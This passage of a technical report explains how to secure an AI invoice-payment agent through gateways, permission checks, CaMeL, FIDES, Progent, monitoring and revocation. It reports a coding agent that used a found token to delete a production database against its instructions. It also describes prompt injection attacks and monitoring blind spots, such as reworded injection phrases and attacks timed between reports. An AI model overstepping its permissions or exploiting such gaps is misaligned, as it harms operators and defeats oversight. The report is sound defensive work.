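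Filtering takes less work. The harness could replace every bank account number with a placeholder such as "ACCOUNT-1" before the first model call and restore the number when it queues the payment. A hijacked model can't reveal a number it never received. Scanning outgoing text for things that look like account numbers is weaker, because a model that has seen a number can write it in words or split it up. Neither method works well for information the model needs for its task, such as prices and delivery terms.

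A data budget limits how much the agent may send. If each invoice takes three calls of 20 kilobytes, 200 invoices a day use 12 megabytes, and the wholesaler might set the daily limit at 15. Copying a 40-gigabyte archive of scanned documents would then take more than seven years. But a list of 3,000 suppliers at 100 bytes each is only 300 kilobytes and would fit into the spare allowance on the first day. A limit of 100 kilobytes per invoice would at least force the agent to spread the list over several jobs.

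The wholesaler should probably mask account numbers, set a budget for each invoice and keep using the API. An operator whose agent reads medical records or unpublished designs has a stronger case for hosting the model, because the model has to read the sensitive text itself.

### What separation costs

Some invoices arrive as a link to a supplier's website, and an agent without web access can't open them. If that applies to 12 of the 200 invoices a day and a clerk needs three minutes for each, the restriction adds 36 minutes of work a day. The wholesaler could instead build a download service that fetches files from listed supplier sites, but it would then have another outbound connection to maintain.

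The rules also need upkeep. Every new tool needs an entry in the firewall's list, and a connection can break when a supplier moves its website. Staff under pressure may then add a broad temporary exception and forget to remove it. Giving each rule an owner and an expiry date would help. So would recalculating what the agent can reach after every change, because a dangerous connection may start at a tool rather than at the agent.

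AI companies have a much harder job isolating their systems. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) cites an OpenAI security engineer who said that training requires access to many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the safety benefits would justify this burden for a company acting alone.

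OpenAI's offline collection avoids that move but gives its models only a copy of the web to learn from. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées* reports that Anthropic considers complex web research hard to simulate faithfully offline. But Anthropic has also limited its newest models' access to the live internet. Its wider security effort, most of which came before it discovered the incidents, temporarily took about 150 product engineers away from their usual work. That figure also covers reliability and privacy work, so it overstates the effort spent on separation.

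The invoice agent needs few connections, so blocking the rest barely limits its work. Blocking connections would be more limiting for an agent that has to search the web and also read internal records. The Australian guidance recommends separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on what passes between them. If the wholesaler wanted to research new suppliers, one agent could search the web without access to internal systems and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as a company number and a country code. Ordinary software would check each field before a second agent, with internal access but no web access, used the form. Fields this restricted have no room for a planted instruction, but the company number could still be false, so someone would have to check it against the official register.

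## Deciding each tool call outside the agent

Segmentation leaves the invoice agent's connection to the payment queue open, so something outside the agent has to check each payment request. The need for such a check long predates language models.

### The confused deputy

Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code, stored in a system directory called SYSX. The compiler had permission to write any file in SYSX because it kept statistics there, as Agent Communications Vault's *The Confused Deputy (or why capabilities might have been invented)* explains. Users could choose a file to receive debugging output, and one user chose BILL, the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did,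 and it overwrote the billing records.

Lecture slides from Aarhus University (2023) consider the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users sometimes have good reason to write elsewhere. It could refuse to write to BILL, but SYSX may contain other sensitive files. The slides quote Hardy's diagnosis that the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources", the user and its own licence. In a message to a web standards mailing list, Karp describes the same problem at the policy decision point, which receives only the service's credential and so can't determine whether a write serves the company or the user.

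At the wholesaler, the sender of an email has no permission to pay anyone, but the invoice agent does. If the email gives a new account number and the agent copies it into a payment request, the queue can check only the agent's credential, which is valid. The account number corresponds to BILL. A list of forbidden accounts would fail, like a list of forbidden files, because nobody can complete it. The wholesaler can instead remove the account number from the request. The agent then names an order, and ordinary software looks up the account to pay.

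### One payment through a tool gateway

A tool gateway is an enforcement point between an agent and its tools that holds the real credentials and checks every call. One payment could pass through it like this:

1. The model asks to queue a payment. The harness sends the request to the gateway, along with a token that identifies the agent, Keller and the invoice:

```json
{ "tool": "queue_payment", "order": 7731,
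  "invoice": "R-2208", "amount": 4180.00 }
```

2. The gateway verifies the token and rejects any request with a field that the tool doesn't define, such as `account`.
3. The policy decision point checks whether this agent may make this payment for Keller. It reads the current records to confirm that order 7731 is open, the goods have arrived, the amount matches and nobody has paid the invoice.
4. The gateway takes the supplier's account number from the supplier register and adds it to the request.
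5. The gateway calls the payment queue with a credential that neither the harness nor the model ever receives. A hijacked agent can't reveal it.
6. The queue returns a full record, including the account number. The gateway passes on only the word "queued" and a reference number, because whatever it returns becomes part of the model's next input.

An email with a false account number cannot redirect this payment, even if it convinces the model. An attacker would next target the register, so the agent should have no tool that changes bank details, and a clerk should confirm each change by calling the supplier on a number already on file. An attacker could still send a false invoice against a real open order. The gateway would then pay the real supplier too early, but that payment can usually be recovered.

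In a response to NIST's concept paper, Project Navi (2026) proposes IronClaw, a design that divides this work among three containers: an untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged runner. At the wholesaler, the broker would carry out steps 2 to 4, and the runner would hold the credential and make the call in step 5. It is safer to keep the credential out of the broker, which has to process whatever a hijacked agent sends. IronClaw also includes temporary permissions, called capability leases, and a procedure for obtaining a person's informed consent. Project Navi designed it for software development agents and drew on experience with its own platform. That suggests the design is practical, but gives little indication of how well it would withstand an attack.

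### The intersection of three permissions

According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), security teams have to verify not only an agent's credential but also whom it is acting for and whether its tasks stay within permitted bounds. The policy decision point can combine these checks in one rule:

effective permission = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's permissions

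The symbol ∩ means intersection, so the gateway allows an action only if all three sets contain it. Suppose Keller may queue payments of up to €10,000 and change suppliers' bank details. The agent may queue payments of up to €8,000 against open orders. The task for invoice R-2208 permits one payment of €4,180 for order 7731.

| Request | User | Agent | Task | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
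| Pay €4,180 for order 7731 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Pay €4,180 for order 7802 | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Change the supplier's bank details | Yes | No | No | Refuse |
| Pay €4,180 for order 7731 on behalf of a trainee with a €2,000 limit | No | Yes | Yes | Refuse |

The last row prevents a confused deputy inside the company, since the trainee can't use the agent's higher limit. When an invoice arrives at night, the agent acts in its own name and only two sets remain, so the wholesaler should give the agent a lower limit for those hours.

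Ordinary software has to write the task's permissions from the order record, because if the model wrote them after reading the email, an attacker could use the email to change them. The email still supplies the order number, so an attacker can choose which open order the task uses but can't set the amount or the recipient.

Limits also have to apply to totals. If an agent splits a €14,000 invoice into two payments of €7,000, each payment stays below both limits. The gateway can stop this by adding up all payments for an invoice and comparing the sum with the limits.

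These decisions go out of date quickly, which is why the Australian Signals Directorate warns about checking permissions only at start-up. If the wholesaler's gateway approved order 7731 at 9:00 and stored that decision, it would still pay at 11:40, even if a clerk had recorded at 11:20 that the goods had been returned.

A fresh check can fail too if two requests arrive together. If a supplier sends the same invoice twice, two copies of the harness might both find it unpaid. The queue should mark the invoice as paid in the same database operation that creates the payment, so the second attempt fails.

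### Tokens that can only become narrower

Suppose the invoice agent asks a second agent to check a freight charge, which requires only read access to order 7731. With ordinary token exchange, the authorisation server has to issue the narrower token. Some token designs, such as macaroons, the best known, let the holder narrow a token without contacting the server but don't allow the holder to widen it.

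They do this with a keyed hash, HMAC, which nobody can compute without the key. The server and the order tool share a secret key K. Each condition on the token uses the previous result as its key:

s₀ = HMAC(K, "token 5521")  
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "read orders only")  
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "order 7731 only")  
s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "expires at 12:00")

The server gives the invoice agent the first condition and s₁. The invoice agent adds two conditions, computes s₃, and passes the second agent the list of conditions and s₃, but not s₁ or s₂. The order tool recomputes the chain from K and checks that the result matches the value it received and that the request meets every condition. The second agent could add another condition, but to remove "order 7731 only" it would need s₁, which it can't compute from s₃.

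This limits the damage if an attacker hijacks the second agent, but a hijacked invoice agent still has s₁ and can read every order. The narrower token also doesn't restrict the text that the second agent sends back, which may contain instructions.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. An agent that reads strangers' emails can do little harm if it has no access to anything valuable. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

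- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not run without human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta's example is an email assistant that reads a spam message and follows the instructions in it to forward the user's private mail to an attacker. Removing any one property stops the attack. The assistant could read only mail from trusted senders, work without real private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

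The invoice agent has all three properties. Restricting it to known senders would not remove A, because an attacker may have broken into a supplier's mailbox. Removing B would leave it with no orders to check, so C is the only property left to remove. Meta accepts an assistant that writes only to trusted recipients, so an invoice agent that pays only accounts on file seems to qualify too. The rule then depends entirely on how well the gateway and the supplier register enforce that restriction.

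The wholesaler could also split the work into two sessions, one that reads the email and one that requests the payment. As with the two agents for supplier research, only fixed fields would pass between the sessions. These would be an order number, an invoice number and an amount.

Meta doesn't claim the rule covers an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. An agent that splits invoices to avoid an approval step could comply fully with the rule.

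### CaMeL and its planner

A planted instruction can't change a plan that the agent made before reading it. CaMeL, a 2025 design, relies on this idea and develops Simon Willison's earlier proposal to divide an agent between two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. For the invoice agent, the steps would be:

1. A planning model receives the operator's task and the tool descriptions, but not the email. It writes a short program.
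2. An interpreter runs the program and keeps each tool's result in a variable that the planning model never sees.
3. When the program needs something from the email, a second model reads it. This model has no tools, so a planted instruction can change its answer but can't make it call anything.
4. The interpreter records which sources each value came from and checks the operator's rules before every tool call.

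```python
email = read_email("R-2208")
order_no = reader("Which order does this invoice give?", email)
order = look_up_order(order_no)
queue_payment(order.number, order.amount)
```

The email can change `order_no`, but it can't add a fifth line. If the planning model had taken the amount from the email, a rule that amounts must come from the order system would have blocked the payment.

Researchers often test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted instructions. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks and completed a comparable share of tasks, but defences based on prompts or training remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them.

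CaMeL's protection doesn't automatically extend to several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database, another sent messages and a third coordinated them. All three used CaMeL, without additional rules on data. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address.

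The planted text did not change the first two programs. But the coordinator inserted the summary into its written request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instruction. The messaging agent's planning model read the planted text and added a line that emailed the data out. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

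Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, so the receiving agent's planning model sees only the instructions. In a multi-agent extension of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2 per cent rate suggests that the benchmark's attacks rarely exploit the weakness, but an attacker who knows about it could target it. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the most capable models. Ilia Shumailov helped develop both systems, so these results are not an independent replication.

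### FIDES and its data labels

An agent that plans everything in advance works poorly when its next step depends on what it reads. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the model plan as it goes but labels all data.

Each label marks the data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. When the agent combines two items, the result is untrusted if either item is, and only people allowed to read both items may read the result. If purchasing and finance may read an order, and finance and management may read a contract, only finance may read a summary of the two.

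The harness then enforces two rules before a tool call. The agent may take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced its decision, and it may send data only to people whom the label permits to read it. In an ordinary agent, one email would make the whole context untrusted and block every later payment. FIDES avoids this as follows:

1. The harness stores the email in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, so the context stays trusted.
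2. The planning model asks a separate model without tools to pick the matching order from a list of open orders.
3. The harness forces the answer to be one item from that list and labels it as untrusted but limited to a fixed choice.
4. The operator's rules may allow such an answer to influence a payment, although they would block free text.

With 64 open orders, the email can pass on at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits of information, far too little for an instruction. It can still cause the wrong order to be chosen.

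Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with GPT-4o. They left out the forced answers in step 3, which they considered unnecessary for most of these tasks. Without the rules, an ordinary agent carried out 152 of the planted instructions and FIDES carried out 21, so hiding the text was not enough to stop every attack. With the rules on, no attack succeeded against either agent.

The rules reduced the number of completed tasks considerably, even when nobody attacked:

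| Tasks completed, per cent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The simple average across the four areas falls from 84 per cent for the unprotected agent to 50 per cent for FIDES. A better model helps, and with OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks. But some failures were by design, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules prohibit. The wholesaler can avoid much of this loss because it takes payment details from its own records instead of the invoice.

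The perfect security score also depends on how Costa and colleagues labeled data and counted successful attacks. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. An operator has no list of attacks to work from and could easily label a field as trusted when an outsider can write to it. They also reviewed by hand the attacks that AgentDojo recorded as successful and dismissed three against FIDES, for example because a rule had blocked the call.

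### Progent and its changing rules

CaMeL and FIDES both require a redesigned agent. Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe, fits between an existing agent and its tools. It checks the tool's name and arguments against rules and refuses every call that no rule allows. A rule for the invoice agent might be:

```text
allow queue_payment when order == 7731 and amount <= 4180
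```

A language model writes the first rules from the user's request. As the agent learns more, the model may propose new ones, and a planted instruction could influence these proposals. Progent therefore compares the old and new rules with a solver, a program that can prove logical statements. If A(P) is the set of calls that rules P allow, Progent accepts new rules P′ automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

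In words, the new rules must not allow any call that the old ones refused. Lowering the limit to €4,000 passes this test, but adding order 7802 doesn't, so someone has to approve that change. The guarantee applies only between approvals and doesn't cover whether the first rules were right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for depending on correct rules and warns that malicious tool results might loosen them. The comparison in Progent's current version addresses the risk of loosening, provided that the approver refuses harmful changes.

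Progent reduced the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many tasks as before. They automatically approved every proposed expansion of the agent's permissions to simulate a careless user. With the first set of rules and no updates, 2.5 per cent of attacks succeeded. Shi and colleagues excluded two attacks that steer the agent towards another legitimate hotel, because Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions.

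A 1 per cent success rate is still high when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each of 100 emails independently had a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 63 per cent. The invoice agent's fixed checks on orders and accounts should therefore stay in place, whatever rules a model writes for a particular task.

Progent can combine an organisation's permanent rules with rules for the task. It applies the permanent rules first, and if one explicitly allows a call, it never checks the task's rules, so a call can go through without both sets allowing it. A permanent rule that allowed `queue_payment` would therefore let the agent pay the wrong order. The wholesaler should use the permanent rules for prohibitions and harmless read access, and leave payments to the task's rules.

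### Human approval

A person can catch cases that nobody wrote a rule for. When Shi and colleagues had a human review every expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded, but they assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would never, for example, give the agent unrestricted use of a money transfer tool.

Keller may no longer be reviewing invoices carefully by four in the afternoon. Approving 200 invoices a day at 30 seconds each would take her 100 minutes. If one invoice in 2,000 were fraudulent, she would see a fraud about once every ten working days. Costa and colleagues warn of such "confirmation fatigue" but don't measure it, and Meta says its rule can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

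It would be better to show Keller only the invoices that the gateway can't match to an open order. If those are 5 per cent of the total, she has ten a day and can spend several minutes on each. In Shi and colleagues' tests, 6 per cent of rule updates needed approval, but the share in real office work could be quite different.

The approval screen should show the order, the amount and the account as the wholesaler's own systems record them. A hijacked model can write a convincing reason for almost any payment, so its explanation should not be the main thing Keller sees. Her approval should apply only to those recorded details, which the gateway can enforce by storing a hash of them and asking again if anything changes. The agent must not be able to press the approval button itself, for example by using a browser in which Keller is logged in.

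### The deleted PocketOS database

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, kept its database with the cloud provider Railway. A coding agent deleted the database on Friday 24 April 2026. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, places the deletion on the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* also gives 24 April.

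By Crane's account, the agent, Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of the system when a credential didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. The company kept that token for managing web domains, but it also worked for deletions, and Railway's API required no confirmation. One call removed the live database and its visible backups in nine seconds. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested.

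Crane published the agent's written "confession" as evidence. The confession shows that the instructions were in the agent's context, but a model's later explanation of its actions is newly generated text, not a record of why it acted. His practical conclusion is sounder: instructions to a model are advisory, so the API and its tokens have to enforce the limits.

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, said the customer could have chosen a token for a single workspace or project, but conceded that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Both can be partly right, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works, whereas Crane wanted one that could change domains but not delete data. Railway's separate system for outside apps offers finer permissions.

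A tool gateway alone would not have stopped the agent, because the agent called the API directly with a token it had found. The operator also has to keep usable credentials out of the agent's files and block network routes that bypass the gateway.

### Making actions reversible

Railway's dashboard already let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, but its API deleted the volume immediately. Crane first had to restore a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reports, and extended the 48-hour delay to the API. The delay protects against an agent's error even if every earlier check fails, and it has no drawback when the deletion was correct.

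It requires someone to notice in time. Crane noticed within ten minutes, but if a deletion happens on a Friday afternoon, the 48 hours end on Sunday, before most offices reopen. The wholesaler could hold each payment until ten o'clock on the next working day and send Keller a list of the recipients that morning. The agent should be able to add payments to the queue but not release them early. A bank may be unable to recover a transfer, and nobody can recall a confidential document from a stranger's mailbox, so Keller's limited attention is best spent on actions like these.

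## Monitoring behaviour and withdrawing access

Holding a payment overnight helps only if someone notices the error before morning. To notice it, the wholesaler needs a reliable record of what the agent did. The harness's own log is not reliable enough, because an attacker who takes over the harness can write anything in it. Even an intact harness records only the events its programmers thought of.

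### Records from outside the agent

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a log made inside the agent application can miss connections between the agent and other programs. In one test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated program on the same machine later read it. A tracing tool inside the application recorded the agent's steps but not the connection to the other program.

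Their own monitor runs in the operating system's kernel using eBPF, a Linux mechanism that runs small, pre-checked programs whenever a chosen event occurs. The monitor marks each process the agent starts, each file a marked process writes and each process that reads a marked file. It reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs and slowed the test workloads by 0.2 to 3.5 per cent. However, the researchers had designed the chain themselves, and the monitor can't follow data through memory-mapped files or network connections. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) also warns that a monitor attached to one process misses its child processes unless operators extend it to them.

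For the invoice agent, kernel records matter less than those of the exit proxy and the tool gateway. Suppose an email persuades the agent to pay order 7802 instead of 7731:

| Record | What it contains | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating system | The harness sent a few hundred bytes to the gateway at 11:40 | The contents, which are encrypted |
| Exit proxy | The full text of each model call and the reply | What the harness did with the reply |
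| Tool gateway | The agent, Keller, order 7802, the amount and the decision | Why the agent asked for that order |

The proxy adds the API key to each request, so it has to handle the text unencrypted and can save it. If the model's reply contains order 7731 but the gateway received 7802, something altered the request in the harness. If both records contain 7802, the wholesaler should look for the cause in the email. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends this kind of cross-check, with several independent monitoring systems comparing an agent's reports with system logs. It also warns that agents' logs can grow very large, but the invoice agent sends only 12 megabytes a day.

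### Making changes to the log visible

The agent has no account on the log server, but an intruder or a dishonest administrator might. A chain of hashes can expose later changes. The server stores a hash with each record and computes it from the record and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ || recordₙ)

A security chip uses this construction for its measurements. If someone edits the record of the 11:40 payment, its hash and every later hash will no longer match.

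An intruder who controls the log server can recompute all the later hashes, so the server has to send its latest hash regularly to a machine that the intruder doesn't control. If it does so every hour, an intruder who deletes the 11:40 record at 14:00 can't produce a chain that matches the hash sent at noon. An intruder who deletes it at 11:45 can, because the server hasn't yet sent a hash that covers the record. Sending the hash every minute would leave less time for this. The chain can't prevent a compromised gateway from writing a false record.

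### How AEGIS checks an agent's behaviour

Someone still has to read the records, and preferably while the agent is running. Li and colleagues, who described the hijacked authorised agent on supercomputers, built a system called AEGIS to detect it. It works as follows:

1. Each job gets a profile of permitted behaviour. The profile lists the files the agent may use, the network addresses it may contact, the tools it may run, its limits on time and data, and whether it may exchange data with other agents. A user can write the profile, start from a template or have a language model derive it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number, so an attacker can't substitute a more permissive one.
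2. On each machine, an eBPF program observes six system calls, which are requests from a program to the kernel. They cover opening, reading and writing files, connecting to an address, sending data and starting another program.
3. Every second, a collector on the machine signs a report of these events and sends it to a central verifier. The verifier issues random challenges to prevent delayed reports.
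4. The verifier compares the report with the profile and reaches one of five verdicts, from compliant to a critical violation. It also compares agents with each other. If one agent writes a file and another reads it shortly afterwards, the verifier raises an alert for a possible hidden channel. It stores its decisions in a hash-chained log.
5. The response depends on the verdict. AEGIS slows the job after a minor violation, withdraws its access to shared files after a moderate one and pauses it after a severe one. After a critical violation, it ends the job and revokes its credentials.

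AEGIS compares an agent's actions with limits, a method Li and colleagues call behavioural attestation. It can detect a hijack, but only after the agent has done something outside its profile. Code attestation can detect an altered harness before the harness does anything, but it cannot detect a hijack.

Its evidence is also weaker than a hardware-signed report, because a program on the monitored machine collects and signs it. Li and colleagues assume that this program and the kernel are intact, so an operator would still want to attest the code of both.

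### What the AEGIS results support

Li and colleagues tested AEGIS on one 256-core machine with four kinds of attack. In three of them, instructions reached the agent through a shared data file, a temporary folder that another user's job could write to, or a compromised tool. In the fourth, two agents cooperated to smuggle data out. AEGIS caught all four in each of three trials, with a median detection time of about 500 milliseconds. The verifier used less than 0.055 per cent of the processor's time.

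The detection time follows almost entirely from the reporting interval:

| Time between reports | Detection time | Verifier's share of processor time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 0.439 per cent |
| 1 second | 0.5 seconds | 0.039 per cent |
| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.0039 per cent |

Detection always took half the interval because each attack began midway between two reports. An attack that begins just after a report would go undetected for nearly the whole interval.

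Detection in half a second was also apparently too slow to prevent the theft of the test data. In the four attacks, the agents had sent a median of 68, 50, 519 and 503 bytes before detection. The complete stolen payloads in a separate controlled study were 68, 50, 519 and 521 bytes. AEGIS would have limited a longer theft, but these were almost complete when it detected them. Li and colleagues do not report how long it takes to pause or end a job after detection.

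The verifier's low overhead does not include observing system calls. In stress tests that only opened or read files, observing these calls slowed opening by 24 per cent and reading by 28 per cent. Ordinary jobs make such calls far less often, and in simulations with up to 500 agents, most configurations lost less than 5 per cent of their performance.

Detection in the controlled study also depended heavily on the profile. With every check switched on, AEGIS caught all four attacks. Without its list of known injection phrases, it caught three. That list is off by default, and an attacker can evade it by rewording a known phrase. Removing only the data limits, only the list of sensitive files or only the comparison between agents also let one attack through. A profile that restricted only file paths caught none.

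AEGIS raised no alerts during 42 harmless actions in six workflows. This is encouraging but weak evidence that false alarms are rare, because if 7 per cent of harmless actions set off an alert, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 42. The invoice agent makes at least 400 tool calls a day, so a 7 per cent rate would mean at least 28 false alarms daily.

For the invoice agent, missed detections may be a bigger problem than false alarms. When the agent asks to pay the wrong order, it opens no unusual file and contacts no new address, so AEGIS would not flag the request. The gateway already checks the limits that matter (the order, the amount and the recipient) before the payment.

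### Larger tests of other detectors

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of several established detectors, though not of AEGIS. The test compared 55 attack runs, in which a hijacked agent changed its own memory, instructions or configuration, with 60 normal runs.

| Detector | What it reacts to | Attacks caught | False alarms in 60 normal runs |
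| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of six system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 |
| AIDE | Changed files | 52 of 55 | 32 |
| Falco | Events that match written rules | 43 of 55 | 21 |
| CART | Patterns in file writes, learned from examples | 15 of 23 | 3 |

CART covers 23 of the 55 attacks because it can evaluate only those that write to a file in a measurable way. The detectors that caught nearly everything also flagged much of the agents' normal work.

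Chen and colleagues trace the problem to missing context. An agent has to update its memory, and a planted note can be written by the same process, to the same file and with the same system call as a genuine one. In 21 pairs of attacks and matching normal runs, kernel records always showed which file changed and which process wrote it, but looked much the same for both. An AEGIS profile that lets the agent write to its memory would have the same weakness.

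The results on recovery are more useful to the wholesaler. Backups that the agent couldn't reach restored the damaged files in all eight attacks tested, while backups under the agent's own account failed when the attack also deleted them. The wholesaler should therefore copy the agent's notes every night to a separate server that the agent can't reach.

Detectors can also work from tool calls instead of system calls. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses only the logs of a tool gateway. It learns from normal jobs which tools an agent calls and in what order. A language model then summarises the conditions under which each sequence makes sense. The system raises an alarm if a new job's order of calls is unfamiliar, or if the order is familiar but the details don't fit those conditions.

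Liu and colleagues tested their system on two agents, one of which files purchase requests for a car manufacturer, which is close to the invoice agent's work. With the better language models, the system caught about 93 per cent of abnormal jobs and, judging by its precision and accuracy, raised false alarms on roughly 6 per cent of normal ones. In an exercise at a technology company, it caught 132 of 140 manipulated sequences, but Liu and colleagues give no false alarm rate there.

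At 200 invoices a day, a 6 per cent false-alarm rate means 12 false alarms a day. If one invoice in 2,000 is fraudulent, Keller would check about 120 harmless invoices for every fraud. She could manage 12 a day, but if every alarm shut down the agent, an attacker could stop all payments by sending a few odd emails. A doubtful alarm should therefore hold only the invoice that triggered it. An attempt to contact an unlisted address has no innocent explanation in the invoice agent's work, so it can justify suspending the agent at once.

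### Withdrawing access

Suspending an agent means getting every tool to refuse its credentials. Many tools check tokens offline, verifying the signature and expiry time without contacting the authorisation server. Such a tool keeps accepting a withdrawn token until it expires. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests tokens that last about five minutes, so that a withdrawal takes effect at the next renewal. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) warns that without such limits, a token stolen from an AI travel agent could still be used to change someone's flights days later.

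| How a tool learns of a withdrawal | When it starts refusing | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It doesn't; it checks the token offline | When the token expires | A stolen token works until then |
| It asks the authorisation server on every call | At the next call | Every call takes longer, and none succeeds if the server is down |
| The authorisation server notifies it | When the notice arrives | A lost notice leaves the token valid |
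| The token allows only n calls before renewal | After at most n more calls | The agent has to renew tokens more often |

Limiting the number of calls a token allows suits fast agents. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, simulated an agent that makes 100 calls per time step. After its access was withdrawn, the agent made 6,000 more calls with a token that lasted 60 steps, 500 when the notice of withdrawal took five steps to arrive, and 50 when the token allowed 50 calls. These results are mostly simple multiplication, but they illustrate why an expiry time that is harmless for a clerk may be too long for software. The wholesaler already issues a token for each invoice and could make each one valid for a single payment.

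Tokens that an agent has passed on are harder to withdraw. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this problem "largely unsolved" for tokens that agents can narrow without contacting the server. If the invoice agent passed on a narrowed copy of token 5521, the copy still contains that number, so the order tool can refuse both the original and its copies. But someone has to tell every tool that accepts these tokens about the withdrawal. The paper points to the Shared Signals Framework, a standard for sending such notices between systems.

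Work in progress can also continue after the token used to start it is revoked. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent may have used the token to start a long-running job, or to prepare an action that will complete without checking the token again. At the wholesaler, payments already in the queue would go out the next morning even if the agent had lost all its access.

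A complete withdrawal could therefore go like this:

1. The gateway refuses every call from the agent's SPIFFE name. It keeps the list of blocked names in memory, so the check adds almost no delay.
2. The payment queue holds everything the agent has queued since the last invoice that a clerk confirmed.
3. The authorisation server revokes the agent's tokens, including those that other tools obtained on its behalf, and issues no new ones.
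4. An administrator removes the agent's entry from SPIRE. Its current certificate stays valid for another 30 to 60 minutes, so any system that accepts the certificate directly has to block the name too.
5. The firewall closes the agent's zone, and an investigator copies the machine's memory and files before anyone restarts it.

The wholesaler should suspend the agent instead of deleting it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes registered, active, suspended and retired agents, partly so that the records are kept. It also lists reasons to withdraw access that rarely apply to employees, such as a changed prompt or model, a removed tool or a poisoned memory.

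The wholesaler also has to rehearse these steps. In OpenAI's September escape, the automatic shutdown failed, so the agent kept running long after monitoring had flagged it.

### A limit on the loss

These times also limit how much a hijacked agent can cost. The attacker can act until the operator detects the hijack and every relevant system refuses the agent. If the agent can take at most r actions per minute and each can cost at most v, the loss is at most

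L = v × r × (t_d + t_r)

where t_d is the time from the first harmful action to detection and t_r is the time from detection until refusal takes effect. With payments of up to €8,000, two payments a minute and five minutes in total, L is €80,000. Parakhin's limits resemble the part r × t_r, since he counts calls from the moment of withdrawal and leaves out both detection time and value.

The formula holds only under several assumptions:

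- The operator detects the attack. The value of t_d must be the longest possible delay, so a median like the 500 milliseconds for AEGIS isn't enough. If no detector reacts to the attack, t_d lasts until a supplier complains or an auditor finds the payment, and the formula gives no useful limit.
- Something outside the agent enforces v and r. A payment has a maximum amount, but the cost of a leaked customer list has no obvious ceiling. The rate has to cover all copies of the agent together. It also has to hold over short periods, because a limit of 120 payments an hour might allow all 120 in the first minute.
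- The time t_r ends only when the last system refuses. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) makes this distinction in its title for gateways spread over several machines. Passed-on tokens and queued work count as well.
- The damage stops when access does. A stolen password or a false note in the agent's memory can cause new losses after the operator restores access.

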